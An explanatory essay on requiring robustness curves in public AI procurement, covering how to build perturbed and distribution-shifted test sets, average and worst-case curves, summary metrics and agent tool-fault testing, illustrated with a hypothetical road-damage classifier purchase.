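# Robustness reporting requirements in public AI procurement and the cost of testing

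## Why a public buyer would ask for a robustness curve

A robustness curve plots an AI system's performance against the size of a perturbation or distribution shift. A perturbation is a controlled change to a test input, such as blur, noise or a typing error. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use, such as photographs from a different camera. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) proposed that the US Department of Defense request, and in some cases require, such curves when it evaluates AI systems. The idea also applies to any public body that buys AI from a private supplier. These curves are useful to buyers because researchers have repeatedly found that two systems can score alike on an ordinary test but behave very differently on blurred images or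 data from a new sensor.

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models that plan a self-driving car's path from camera images, scoring them from 0 to 100. On clean images, AutoVLA scored 89.48 and OneVL 88.93. When the brightness of every image was halved, AutoVLA fell to 80.41 and OneVL to 88.18. A buyer choosing between them on clean scores would have picked AutoVLA, which loses nine points when the images darken. AutoVLA was the extreme case, but reversals were common. Under simulated snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped rank order.

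The same problem appears in real hospital data. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, trained tumour classifiers on microscope slides stained at a single London hospital. On other slides from that hospital, classifiers built on two large pathology models, Path Foundation and Virchow, had average accuracies of 0.911 and 0.921. On slides from dozens of hospitals, each with its own staining routine, the averages were 0.736 and 0.859, so the gap between the two widened from 1 percentage point to 12.

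A new sensor can also reduce accuracy in ways that some performance measures miss. A classifier typically gives each input a score, and a cut-off turns the scores into yes or no. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) tested models that pick out dividing cells in images from a scanner absent from training. One small model still ranked the cells well, but its cut-off had been set using familiar scanners. On one new scanner, it flagged 21% of cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. Resetting only the cut-off, with labels from the new scanners, raised the model's average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.725 to 0.762. A supplier could truthfully report only the ranking measure, and the buyer would not see the missed cases. A useful curve therefore plots performance at the cut-off that will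 be used in practice.

Even the supplier may not know how robust its product is. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test.

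Some evidence weakens the case for a curve. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data correlate strongly across many models, with exceptions among artificial image corruptions. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, scores from repeated training runs varied only slightly more on shifted data than on ordinary data (average standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 points, leaving out two datasets with small test groups). *WILDS* suggests that its own design, with several sources of training data in each dataset, may explain the modest difference. A buyer would have little need for a curve if the ordinary score always ranked bidders correctly, but a correlation across models of widely different quality is little help in choosing between two finalists with nearly the same score. Such close scores are common. In the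 driving comparison, for example, the five best earlier methods were within 0.83 points of each other.

### What one accuracy figure describes

Suppose a road agency wants software that identifies which photographs from its inspection vans show road damage. The purchase is hypothetical, and any figures attached to it are assumptions, but real councils are trying similar tools. *AI camera trial rolled out to enhance West Sussex highway inspections* (Lepone, 2026) reports on one such trial. Two suppliers, bidder A and bidder B, each offer the agency a classifier, and they quote similar accuracy figures. To judge those figures, the agency has to know which photographs each classifier was tested on.

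Developers normally divide their labelled data into three parts. The classifier learns from the *training data*, a set of photographs, as an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as they can. A good score on these photographs proves little, because the model may have memorised them. Developers therefore hold back a portion, typically 10 to 20% of the training data according to Brown and colleagues, as *validation data*, and use it to choose between versions of the model. This choice introduces another bias, since the winning version may have scored best partly by luck. Developers keep the *test data* out of the process until the end, so the error rate on them estimates the error rate on future photographs.

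The estimate is reliable only if future photographs resemble the test photographs. D'Amour and colleagues describe an ordinary test as a kind of contract about a model's overall performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract doesn't cover data from outside that distribution. If bidder A's test photographs came from the same vans and the same dry summer as its training photographs, its accuracy figure applies only to those conditions. The classifier may do just as well in a wet November, but the figure is not evidence that it will.

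Road-damage detectors can score much lower on images unlike their training data. *PROBE* (2025), which presents a method for adapting these detectors to new places, reports that an existing detector, RT-DETR, scored 87.7% on data resembling its training set but 24.2% and 43.1% on two other collections of road images. Part of that drop probably reflects harder images, so it is a poor measure of the effect of unfamiliar data alone. The change in ranking is more informative, since YOLOv7 scored about three points below RT-DETR on the familiar data, at 84.5%, but beat it on both other collections, with 25.3% and 46.2%.

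Adding perturbations can also easily break the separation between the three parts of the data. If an evaluator makes blurred copies of all the photographs before dividing them, a sharp photograph can end up in the training data and its blurred copy in the test data, which rewards memorization. *RMR-P* (2026), a study of pothole images, avoided this by dividing the clean images first and adding blur and low light afterwards.

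Public buyers often get much less than a well-documented test. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed copies of the FactSheet, a 23-question form that a coalition of US state and local governments asks AI suppliers to fill in. In 21, the supplier reported no performance results. Others gave an overall score on data described only as internal or proprietary, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none reported results on a publicly available dataset. The forms are voluntary and many are public, so suppliers might disclose more in a confidential bid. But a buyer given only an overall score of this kind cannot tell what data it came from or how it would change in different weather.

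### The Lincoln Laboratory proposal

Lincoln Laboratory is a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs with US federal funding. Brown and colleagues wrote for the Defense Department's evaluators. They had observed that the defence community often did not follow AI researchers' testing practices.

A developer, an evaluator and an operator divide the work on a model. The developer, often a defence contractor, designs the model with training and validation data. The evaluator, often a separate government team or an independent outside body, sets the requirements and tests the model on data the developer has never seen. The operator uses the model in the field and monitors its performance. In a civilian purchase, the supplier is usually the developer, and the buyer is the operator and sometimes the evaluator.

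The roles of developer and evaluator need separating because the developer, though it wants a model that works, also has a very strong motive to pass whatever test the evaluator sets. If the test measures only accuracy on a known dataset, a model that has memorised the data can outscore one that copes with real-world variety. Brown and colleagues conclude that the developer's own assessment should not replace the evaluator's, and that test data no longer count as unseen once the developer has had them. The evaluator therefore needs a hidden test set, which the developer has never seen. The evaluator can keep the set hidden by requiring delivery of the model and running the test in-house.

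An ordinary test on hidden data covers only the conditions in that data, so Brown and colleagues add two kinds of uncertainty. *Sample uncertainty* concerns small changes to individual inputs, such as blur or noise added to a photograph of a pothole. *Distribution uncertainty* concerns a set of inputs that differs from what the designers assumed, such as photographs from a new camera or of a road surface missing from the training data. An evaluator can study sample uncertainty by altering existing test photographs. To study distribution uncertainty, someone has to find, collect or simulate different data and decide how much it differs from the original. Brown and colleagues accept that an evaluator may require less accuracy on data that is far from what the system was designed for.

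A robustness curve can show the results for either kind by plotting performance against the size of the change. Brown and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary models. One makes slightly more errors on unaltered data, but its error rate rises slowly as the data change. The other starts out better but soon falls below acceptable performance. Brown and colleagues prefer the first model. They write that the department should "encourage and, when appropriate, require" robustness curves during evaluation, and should give priority to models that tolerate larger perturbations before falling below the desired threshold. They also want evaluators to report both average perturbations and worst-case ones, which are computed to do a particular model the most harm.

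Preferring the model whose curve climbs slowly makes most sense where degraded inputs are common or where an adversary is trying to produce them. A road agency whose photographs are nearly all sharp could reasonably choose the other model. The two curves are illustrations that are not based on data, and Brown and colleagues describe no programme in which a curve changed a choice or prevented a failure. They base their recommendation on argument and on general evidence that models fail under small changes.

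Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more test data cost money to collect or generate, and that tests for distribution uncertainty may need a large initial investment, which they think not every application will justify. In return, the evaluator may find a weakness before the model goes into service, reducing the risk of a dangerous or costly failure. The evaluator has to weigh the expense against this benefit, but Brown and colleagues offer no method for doing so. They do not estimate the cost of a test or a failure, or define when a requirement is "appropriate". This omission matters more to a small buyer than to a defence ministry, because a test of a given size takes a larger share of a smaller contract.

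### Where a test can change a purchase

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* divide a purchase into preparation and planning, publication, selection and award, and contract management. It helps to add a fifth stage, acceptance, when the buyer checks the delivered system before relying on it. The road agency can learn about robustness at almost any stage, but what it can do with that knowledge depends on the stage.

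During market research, the agency has no bids or obligations. It can ask suppliers what tests they have run by sending a request for information, one of the tools in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*. It might also try an openly available classifier on its own blurred photographs. The results can change what the agency buys, or whether it buys at all. If every product fails on the blur the agency's vans produce, it may be wiser to buy better cameras than a better classifier.

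Testing can also take place before an individual purchase. The Department for Transport's *Road condition monitoring standard* requires English local authorities to buy road condition surveys from suppliers that have passed a central approval process. *PAS 2161 Road Condition Monitoring Trials 2025 Report* (Muller, Brittain and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of the technologies on roads in Cumberland, Essex and Liverpool. The trials used the most common rating among 19 road engineers as the benchmark.

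The agency's tender determines what later robustness tests can count for. The agency can make robustness a minimum requirement, which every bid must meet, or an award criterion, a published factor on which competing bids are scored. If it does neither, a robustness curve submitted with a bid earns no points. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) sets out a similar process for human-AI interaction requirements, such as an official's power to override an AI recommendation: buyers write them into the tender, assess them when they select a supplier and verify them before deployment.

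A test can change the winner at evaluation and award, because the agency can still choose either A or B and an evaluator can run the same photographs through both classifiers. The UK guidelines already expect suppliers to demonstrate model testing and performance at this stage, according to a summary by Local Government Lawyer. The bidders' robustness curves would show the agency whether the one with the slightly better score on clear photographs keeps its lead as the photographs get worse.

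By the acceptance stage, the agency has chosen a supplier, say A. A test on photographs from the agency's own vans can still show that A's classifier falls short, and the agency can then withhold acceptance or demand a correction if the contract provides for it. But B is no longer bidding, and starting again takes months. The 50 copies with different seeds give another reason to test at this stage. If A has retrained its classifier since the bid, the delivered version may match the old one on clear photographs but differ on blurred ones.

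Once the system is in use, the agency has its own photographs, which every earlier test tried to approximate. It may replace its cameras, extend the service to other roads or receive an updated model, and any of these changes can make the original test less representative. Monitoring can lead to a repair, a payment dispute or the end of the contract, but it cannot undo the classifier's earlier failures to detect potholes. The agency will not know about those failures unless somebody checks a sample of the photographs that the classifier passed as sound.

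## Building a robustness curve from perturbed test sets

An evaluator who wants to compare bidders A and B on poor photographs can wait for such photographs to arrive or, more quickly, create an artificial test set by using software to degrade photographs that are already labelled. The evaluator builds the curve the same way whether or not scores on this set predict performance on real roads.

### From hazards to test conditions

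The evaluator starts with what can go wrong with the input in use. For images, a good starting point is *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, a table in the documentation of the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), software for degrading test images. The table matches hazards to perturbations and to the parameters that control their strength. For example, it matches a vibrating camera to jitter, with an amplitude in each direction, and fog to haze, with a strength factor and a map of distances in the scene. The table lists no perturbation for shadows, glare or dirt on the lens. All of these are likely on a road, so the agency would need other software or real photographs to test them.

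Suppose the agency chooses blur, because its vans photograph the road while moving. The evaluator then sets a severity scale, which in the running example goes from 0, the unaltered photograph, to 5, with each step adding more blur. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* recommends ranges that reflect realistic operating conditions rather than arbitrary sweeps of numbers. The agency might therefore measure the blur in its own photographs at several van speeds and set severity 5 at the worst it expects. Every classifier looks robust if the scale is too gentle, while a scale that is too harsh makes the curves drop at once and then go flat, because the images have no useful detail left. NRTK also advises deciding before the test how large a drop would matter. In a tender, setting both the scale and the threshold in advance also prevents anyone from choosing them to suit a bidder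 once the results are in.

The evaluator then makes five blurred copies of every test photograph, one for each severity above 0, and keeps the original labels. Because the photographs show the same roads at every severity, any fall in accuracy comes from the blur and not from a harder batch of photographs. Both classifiers should receive identical files.

The labels still need checking, because heavy blur can hide a hairline crack so completely that even a road engineer could not tell the photograph shows damage. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *CNS-Bench*, where they used an image generator to add snow, fog and other changes to pictures. Strong changes sometimes erased the object, and a classifier scored much lower until they removed those pictures. Filtering can also remove too many pictures. A simpler automatic filter discarded 36% of the valid ones, including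 many hard ones, which made the classifier look more robust than it was.

Finally, the evaluator runs both classifiers on all six sets, at the cut-off the agency will use, and plots accuracy against severity. The table gives the results for the example and two mixes of photographs that the vans might produce. All its figures are assumptions.

| Blur severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
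| Accuracy of A (%) | 95 | 93 | 88 | 79 | 66 | 50 |
| Accuracy of B (%) | 92 | 91 | 90 | 87 | 82 | 74 |
| A's lead (points) | +3 | +2 | −2 | −8 | −16 | −24 |
| Share of photographs, blurrier mix (%) | 50 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Share of photographs, sharper mix (%) | 80 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Average and worst-case curves

Blur can run in any direction, so one photograph has many blurred versions at the same severity. A classifier may be right on some and wrong on others. The usual curve takes the average over these versions. Write f for the classifier, xᵢ for photograph number i, yᵢ for its correct label and Tₛ for a random perturbation of severity s. With n test photographs, expected performance at severity s is

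R(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ P( f(Tₛ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ),

where P is the probability of a correct answer. The evaluator estimates R(s) by drawing one or more perturbed versions of each photograph and counting the correct answers.

A worst-case curve gives credit for a photograph only if no permitted perturbation causes an error:

W(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{ f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in Bₛ(xᵢ) }.

Here Bₛ(xᵢ) is the set of all versions of photograph i altered by at most s, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

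As long as every version that Tₛ can draw belongs to Bₛ, the worst-case curve lies at or below the average one. For example, a photograph that the classifier gets right for nine blur directions out of ten adds 0.9 to the sum in R(s) and nothing to the sum in W(s). A photograph adds 1 to W(s) only if the classifier gets every version in Bₛ right, in which case it also adds 1 to R(s). No photograph therefore adds more to W(s) than to R(s). The condition fails when Tₛ adds Gaussian noise, as a common test does, and Bₛ includes only changes up to a fixed limit. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and a worst-case result for changes within the limit does not guarantee anything about noise that sometimes exceeds it.

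W(s) cannot rise with severity, because each larger set of perturbations includes all the smaller ones. R(s) sometimes rises, and NRTK recommends investigating when it does, since the model may have overfitted to particular conditions.

Measuring worst-case robustness requires searching for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each item. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve at size s as the share of items for which this smallest perturbation is larger than s. A search may miss the true minimum and return a larger perturbation, so the measured curve lies at or above the true one, and further searching can lower it but not raise it. A supplier that searches less thoroughly therefore gets a better-looking curve, so a buyer who asks for worst-case figures should also ask how thorough the search was. The searches that Scionis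 and colleagues use need access to the model's internals, which a supplier may not want to give.

The average is usually more relevant to the road agency, because the blur comes from vibration rather than from someone choosing the most damaging kind. The worst case matters more when someone could profit from fooling the classifier, such as a maintenance contractor who loses money for every defect it finds.

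### How the distance measure changes a worst-case curve

The evaluator must choose how to measure the size of a change before "altered by at most s" has a definite meaning. Suppose one edit brightens 10,000 pixels by one level each and another brightens a single pixel by 100 levels. The single-pixel edit is 100 times larger when measured by the largest change to any pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), but 100 times smaller when measured by the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 norm). The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is 100 for both.

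*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows when the choice of norm matters. Its curves plot the share of errors, so they rise where an accuracy curve would fall. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, an item's distance to the boundary in one norm is a fixed multiple of its distance in another. Changing the norm therefore only stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally.

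When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can change with the choice of norm. In one example, Göpfert and colleagues place every point at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary. The ℓ2 curve stays at zero until perturbation size 1 and then jumps to one. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves for the same classifier and points rise in several steps.

The choice of norm also affects how real models rank. Of the 20 models that Scionis and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one came first under the ℓ∞ norm but ranked in the bottom half under each of the three other norms. Its developers had trained it to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. A supplier that may choose the norm for its own report could likewise pick one that favors its model.

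### What a single number leaves out

In the running example, A leads by 2 points at severity 1 and trails by 2 at severity 2. If straight lines join the measured points, the curves cross at severity 1.5, where both classifiers score 90.5%. The agency has to decide which side of the crossing matters more, and if it relies on a summary measure, it can favor one side without noticing.

One such measure is the tolerated severity, the largest severity at which a classifier still meets the buyer's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85%. A drops from 88% to 79% between severities 2 and 3 and reaches 85% at 2.33. B drops from 87% to 82% between severities 3 and 4 and reaches 85% at 3.4, so it tolerates more blur than A. With a threshold of 91%, A tolerates a severity of 1.4 and B only 1.0. B has the higher tolerated severity for thresholds between 50% and 90.5%, and A for those between 90.5% and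 95%. The fractional severities are read off straight lines drawn between the measured points, where the true curve may bend.

The accuracy an agency can expect over a year's photographs is closer to what it needs to know. The evaluator calculates this by multiplying the accuracy at each severity by the share of photographs at that severity and adding up the results. In the blurrier mix from the table, half the photographs are unblurred, and B leads by 90.0% to 89.4%. In the sharper mix, 80% are unblurred, and A leads by 93.2% to 91.4%. The classifiers and their curves are the same in both cases, so the best choice depends on the operating conditions, meaning the range of inputs expected in use and how often each occurs. A plain average of the six accuracy figures gives 86.0% for B and 78.5% for A, but it treats a sixth of all photographs as having the heaviest blur.

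The ranking of real classifiers can also change as a shift becomes more severe. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 shifts, including snow, fog and several artistic styles, at five severities. They trained small add-ons for the image generator and varied the weight of each add-on to control the severity of the shift. Under a painting style, a standard vision transformer (a common type of image model) lost less accuracy than other designs at low severity and more at high severity. Under a cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every severity.

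Dünkel and colleagues' aggregate score adds up the extra errors over all severities and compares the total with that of an older network, AlexNet, so lower is better. The vision transformer scored 0.926, the worst of five designs, while the best scored 0.574. A buyer who saw only this score would not learn that the vision transformer had performed best under mild painting. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at different severities instead of a single aggregate.

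They also record each image's failure point, the smallest severity at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures built up gradually under snow, while most failures under the cartoon style came at around the same severity. Such a cluster appears as a cliff on an accuracy curve. According to NRTK, cliffs are particularly concerning because a small change in conditions causes a large loss. A buyer might reasonably prefer a gentle slope even if average accuracy is the same, particularly when it cannot control where on the severity scale its inputs fall.

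The area under the curve can mislead as much as an average. Scionis and colleagues compare each model's area with that of an imaginary model that matches the best result in the group on every image. Under the ℓ2 norm, two CIFAR-10 models reach 60.4% and 59.5% of that ideal area. But at the perturbation size that benchmarks normally use, the first classifies 58.9% of images correctly and the second 70.3%. Their curves cross at a larger size. As the perturbation size varied, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking.

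### Fitting a formula

Instead of averaging a curve, one can fit a formula to it. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, did this for small neural networks on five datasets. They added Gaussian noise at levels σ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. At each level they estimated a bound that the network's error would stay under with 95% probability, and they divided it by the error without noise. The resulting curve starts near 1 and rises. They then fitted the Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that scientists often use to model growth:

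f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

The parameters a and d are the upper and lower levels, b controls the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The fits had R² values between 0.993 and 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Such a fit smooths out random fluctuations and describes a long curve with four numbers. It also locates the *knee*, the sharpest bend before the steep part of the curve. The error grows slowly up to that point, and Levene and Harris suggest it as a practical limit for some datasets. The knee can come rather late, though. For handwritten digits with noise on every pixel, the error at the knee is already 2.8 times its starting value. For a model of cancer death rates, it is almost 18 times, and Levene and Harris use a doubling of the error as the limit instead.

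Levene and Harris also offer an index for curves that cross. It rescales each fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the noise range over which one curve lies below another. The rescaling keeps the shape of each curve but removes the size of the errors, which matters to a buyer, and this badly distorts the ranking. The cancer model ranks as the most robust of the five, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level, about 0.05. The heart-disease model ranks fourth, although its error never quite doubles.

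The road agency would gain little from such a fit anyway. Levene and Harris had 101 noise levels, but the agency has six severities, and a formula with four adjustable parameters can pass close to many smooth sets of six points. A good fit would therefore be weak evidence that the formula was right. A table of the six measured values would serve the agency better.

### Rows of data

Suppose a public body buys a model that predicts which bridges need inspection from their age, traffic and building material. Age and traffic are numbers, so an evaluator can add noise to them. But a change of ten years in age means much more than a change of ten vehicles in daily traffic, so the noise needs a common scale. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, by Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2024), expresses severity as a percentage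 of each variable's standard deviation. At a severity of 2%, about 99.7% of the altered values lie within 0.06 standard deviations of the original.

The noise also has the same correlations as the data, so if two variables normally rise together, their perturbations tend to as well. Without these correlations, strong noise produces combinations of values that would rarely occur, and a poor score on them matters little. The difference is negligible at low severities.

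The evaluator has to round whole-number variables after adding noise, so a count changes only when the noise reaches 0.5. A model that relies mainly on counts can appear robust at low severity because its inputs have not changed. Prakash and colleagues deal with this by increasing the noise for such variables.

Building material has no natural scale, so replacing steel with concrete is not a small change, and it may contradict the rest of the row. Levene and Harris do not perturb categories. Prakash and colleagues advise caution about doing so, but for models that depend heavily on categories, they construct an artificial distance between records and allow only combinations that occur in the training data. A buyer could also plot accuracy against the share of records with a wrong or missing category. This would show how worse data entry affects accuracy, without anyone having to decide whether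 steel is closer to concrete or to timber.

The choice of vertical axis also matters. Prakash and colleagues measure how much a model's predictions change when its inputs change. This measure doesn't require labels, which helps when they are scarce. But a model that gave every bridge the same risk score would be perfectly stable and useless, so a buyer needs to see accuracy as well.

### Reworded and misspelled text

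To test how a language model handles typing errors, an evaluator can misspell 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in each question and plot accuracy against the percentage. Rewording has no comparable unit, so researchers use named levels.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction. At the *mild* level it swapped synonyms or changed the formality, at *medium* it reordered the information, and at *strong* it rewrote the whole request in a conversational style. The main results use a fourth level, *naturalistic*, which imitates real users' typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

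They also define three levels of format change. The mild level only renames data fields, the medium level also changes date and number formats, and the severe level adds abbreviations and irrelevant text. Each level includes the changes below it, so their order is clear. The rewording levels involve different kinds of change, and nobody can say whether "strong" is twice as severe as "medium". The evaluator should plot such levels as separate bars, with examples of each, and not connect them with a line or calculate a tolerated severity.

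Rewording can also change the task by accident. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A naturalistic version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Someone must check that each reworded question still asks for the same thing and is no easier, just as someone must check that a crack is still visible in a blurred photograph.

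Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the perturbed tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. By this measure, models varied substantially in their sensitivity to rewording, while most scored near the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. They find this counterintuitive, since technical failures seem harder to handle than rewording. The way they simulated those failures may partly explain this pattern.

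### Agents and their tools

The models in that study worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a bookings database. An evaluator can perturb the tools as well as the instructions. The probability that a call fails is a natural scale for tool faults. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) used probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A Claude model still completed 40 to 45% of its tasks at a probability of 0.4, while a Llama model's completion rate fell from 20% to 8%.

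The stated fault rate may differ from the rate at which faults reach the agent. Rabanser and colleagues set a fault rate of 20%, but in their pseudocode the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. If the tests ran this way, only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent, a far milder test than a 20% rate. A buyer should ask for the rate of faults that reach the agent.

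Other changes to an agent's surroundings have no usable scale. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one of four things at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the tools. They removed information, added something irrelevant or inserted something false, giving 12 kinds of perturbation. On a benchmark of professional office work, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 without perturbations, but averaged 54.1 and 36.4 respectively across the 12 kinds.

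Xu and colleagues then found that larger edits to the tools did not do more harm to Hunyuan-3-High's performance. Rewriting a tool's description, the smallest edit, reduced success by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool entirely reduced it by only 5. A missing tool is easier to notice than a false description, which triggers no error message. Each group had between 6 and 23 cases, so the exact differences are uncertain, but an evaluator who measured severity by the size of the edit would have put the most harmful edit at the mild end of the curve.

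When the test conditions don't fall on a scale, a table of them can replace the curve. *Bench2Robust* (2026) sorts tool failures by whether the agent should retry, switch to another tool, or stop and hand the task over. It also separates failures that produce an error message from wrong replies that come without one. A buyer could ask for the success rate in each category and the lowest of these rates, since an average might hide the fact that an agent never notices corrupted replies.

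A robustness table should give absolute scores as well as relative losses. In the office benchmark, Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss of ten models, 2.5%, but its score fell from only 40.0 to 39.0. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% and still scored 80.6. If a tender rewarded only small relative losses, Kimi-K3 would rank above GPT-5.6-Sol despite scoring about half as much.

Agents need repeated runs because their results vary even when nothing has changed. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 515 combinations of model and task in which the same model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. If an evaluator runs an agent once with working tools and once with a fault, a difference between the two may be luck. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran each task five times. With T tasks and K runs of each, expected performance at severity s becomes

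R(s) = (1/TK) Σₜ Σₖ yₜₖ(s),

where yₜₖ(s) is 1 if run k of task t succeeds and 0 if it fails. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) adds a useful control. It judges recovery from a fault against how often two fault-free runs of the same model agree, so that ordinary variation does not count as damage. Xu and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, on 25 tasks, so the identical clean scores of 64.0 may be partly a coincidence. The 18-point gap under perturbation comes from 300 runs for each model and is harder to put down to chance.

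Two agents can have the same average success rate over many runs but differ in ways that matter in practice. One might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. With the first agent, the buyer can assign the failing tasks to staff. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, which is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

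Perturbations can also make an agent more expensive to run even when it still succeeds. Xu and colleagues found that successful runs with Hunyuan-3-High used on average 73% more tokens (the units of text for which suppliers usually charge) under perturbation. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. A buyer who pays by use could ask for a second curve with cost per completed task on the vertical axis.

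## Distribution-shifted test sets and how well artificial tests predict field performance

Artificial test sets, such as blurred copies of photographs, sometimes help to rank systems, but they are a poor guide to the accuracy that any one system will reach in the field. A blurred copy still shows the same road in the same season, taken with the same camera. To test a classifier on other roads or with another camera, an evaluator has to collect and label new photographs, which costs far more than running a blur filter. Artificial tests that predicted the results would save buyers most of that expense.

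### Assembling a shifted test set

Brown and colleagues advise evaluators to combine expertise in the task with knowledge of the original data, and to look for shifts that could realistically occur. The road agency could collect photographs from a neighbouring county with concrete roads, from November, or from the camera it plans to buy next. It could also hold back its most recent photographs, which show repairs and road markings that didn't exist when the suppliers trained their classifiers. In a medical purchase, the shift might be in the patients' age or sex. Whether a test set is shifted depends on each supplier's training data. November photographs, for example, are not a shift for a classifier trained on two winters of them. The agency therefore needs each bidder to describe its training data.

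Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to explain. If the November photographs also come from another county and a new camera, a fall in accuracy has three possible causes.

The share of damaged roads can also change without anyone intending it. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of damaged stretches and 95% of sound ones. If 10% of the photographs show damage, its accuracy is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 95 = 93.5%. If the share rises to 40% in winter, accuracy falls to 89%, although the classifier recognises each kind as well as before.

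In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) removed this effect by matching. They tested pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from an unfamiliar make of scanner. They sorted these images by diagnosis and age group, then dropped some at random until the proportions matched those of the ordinary test set. The scarcest group limits the size of a matched set, and their smallest comparison kept only 910 images, 65 of them with pneumonia. Matching suits an agency that wants to isolate the effect of a new camera, but one that wants to forecast its winter accuracy should keep the true winter share of damage.

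The original and shifted test sets need to be labelled with equal care, or a difference in labelling will look like a loss of robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, using only shifted sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. Earlier research had found that people scored about as well on one of these sets as on the original, so harder or mislabelled pictures alone did not explain the classifiers' lower scores on it. The road agency could have the same engineers label its summer and November photographs under the same instructions.

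When evaluators make a test harder by selecting photographs that an existing classifier gets wrong, the scores can depend heavily on which classifier they used. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a model called ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger models, each extra percentage point on the ordinary test came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. If the agency gathered difficult photographs by running bidder A's classifier and keeping its mistakes, the test would be unfair to A.

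### Measuring how far the data have shifted

A robustness curve needs a number on its horizontal axis. For shifted data, Brown and colleagues suggest either a standard distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or a measure that experts design for the task. The divergence of new data P from design data Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where pⱼ is the share of category j in the new data and qⱼ its share in the design data. It is zero when all the shares are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that 90% of the design photographs show dry roads and 10% wet ones, while a November set is half and half. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511. The table adds two more test sets, and all its shares are assumptions.

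| Test set | Dry (%) | Wet (%) | Divergence from design data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as design data | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| July | 100 | 0 | 0.105 |
| October | 74 | 26 | 0.104 |
| November | 50 | 50 | 0.511 |

July and October are almost equally far from the design data, but July is probably easier than the design data and October harder. Real shifts can also improve a classifier's performance. In Stammel and colleagues' X-ray experiments, performance fell on one make of scanner and rose on the other, even after matching. A curve plotted against divergence could therefore rise and fall for reasons unrelated to robustness.

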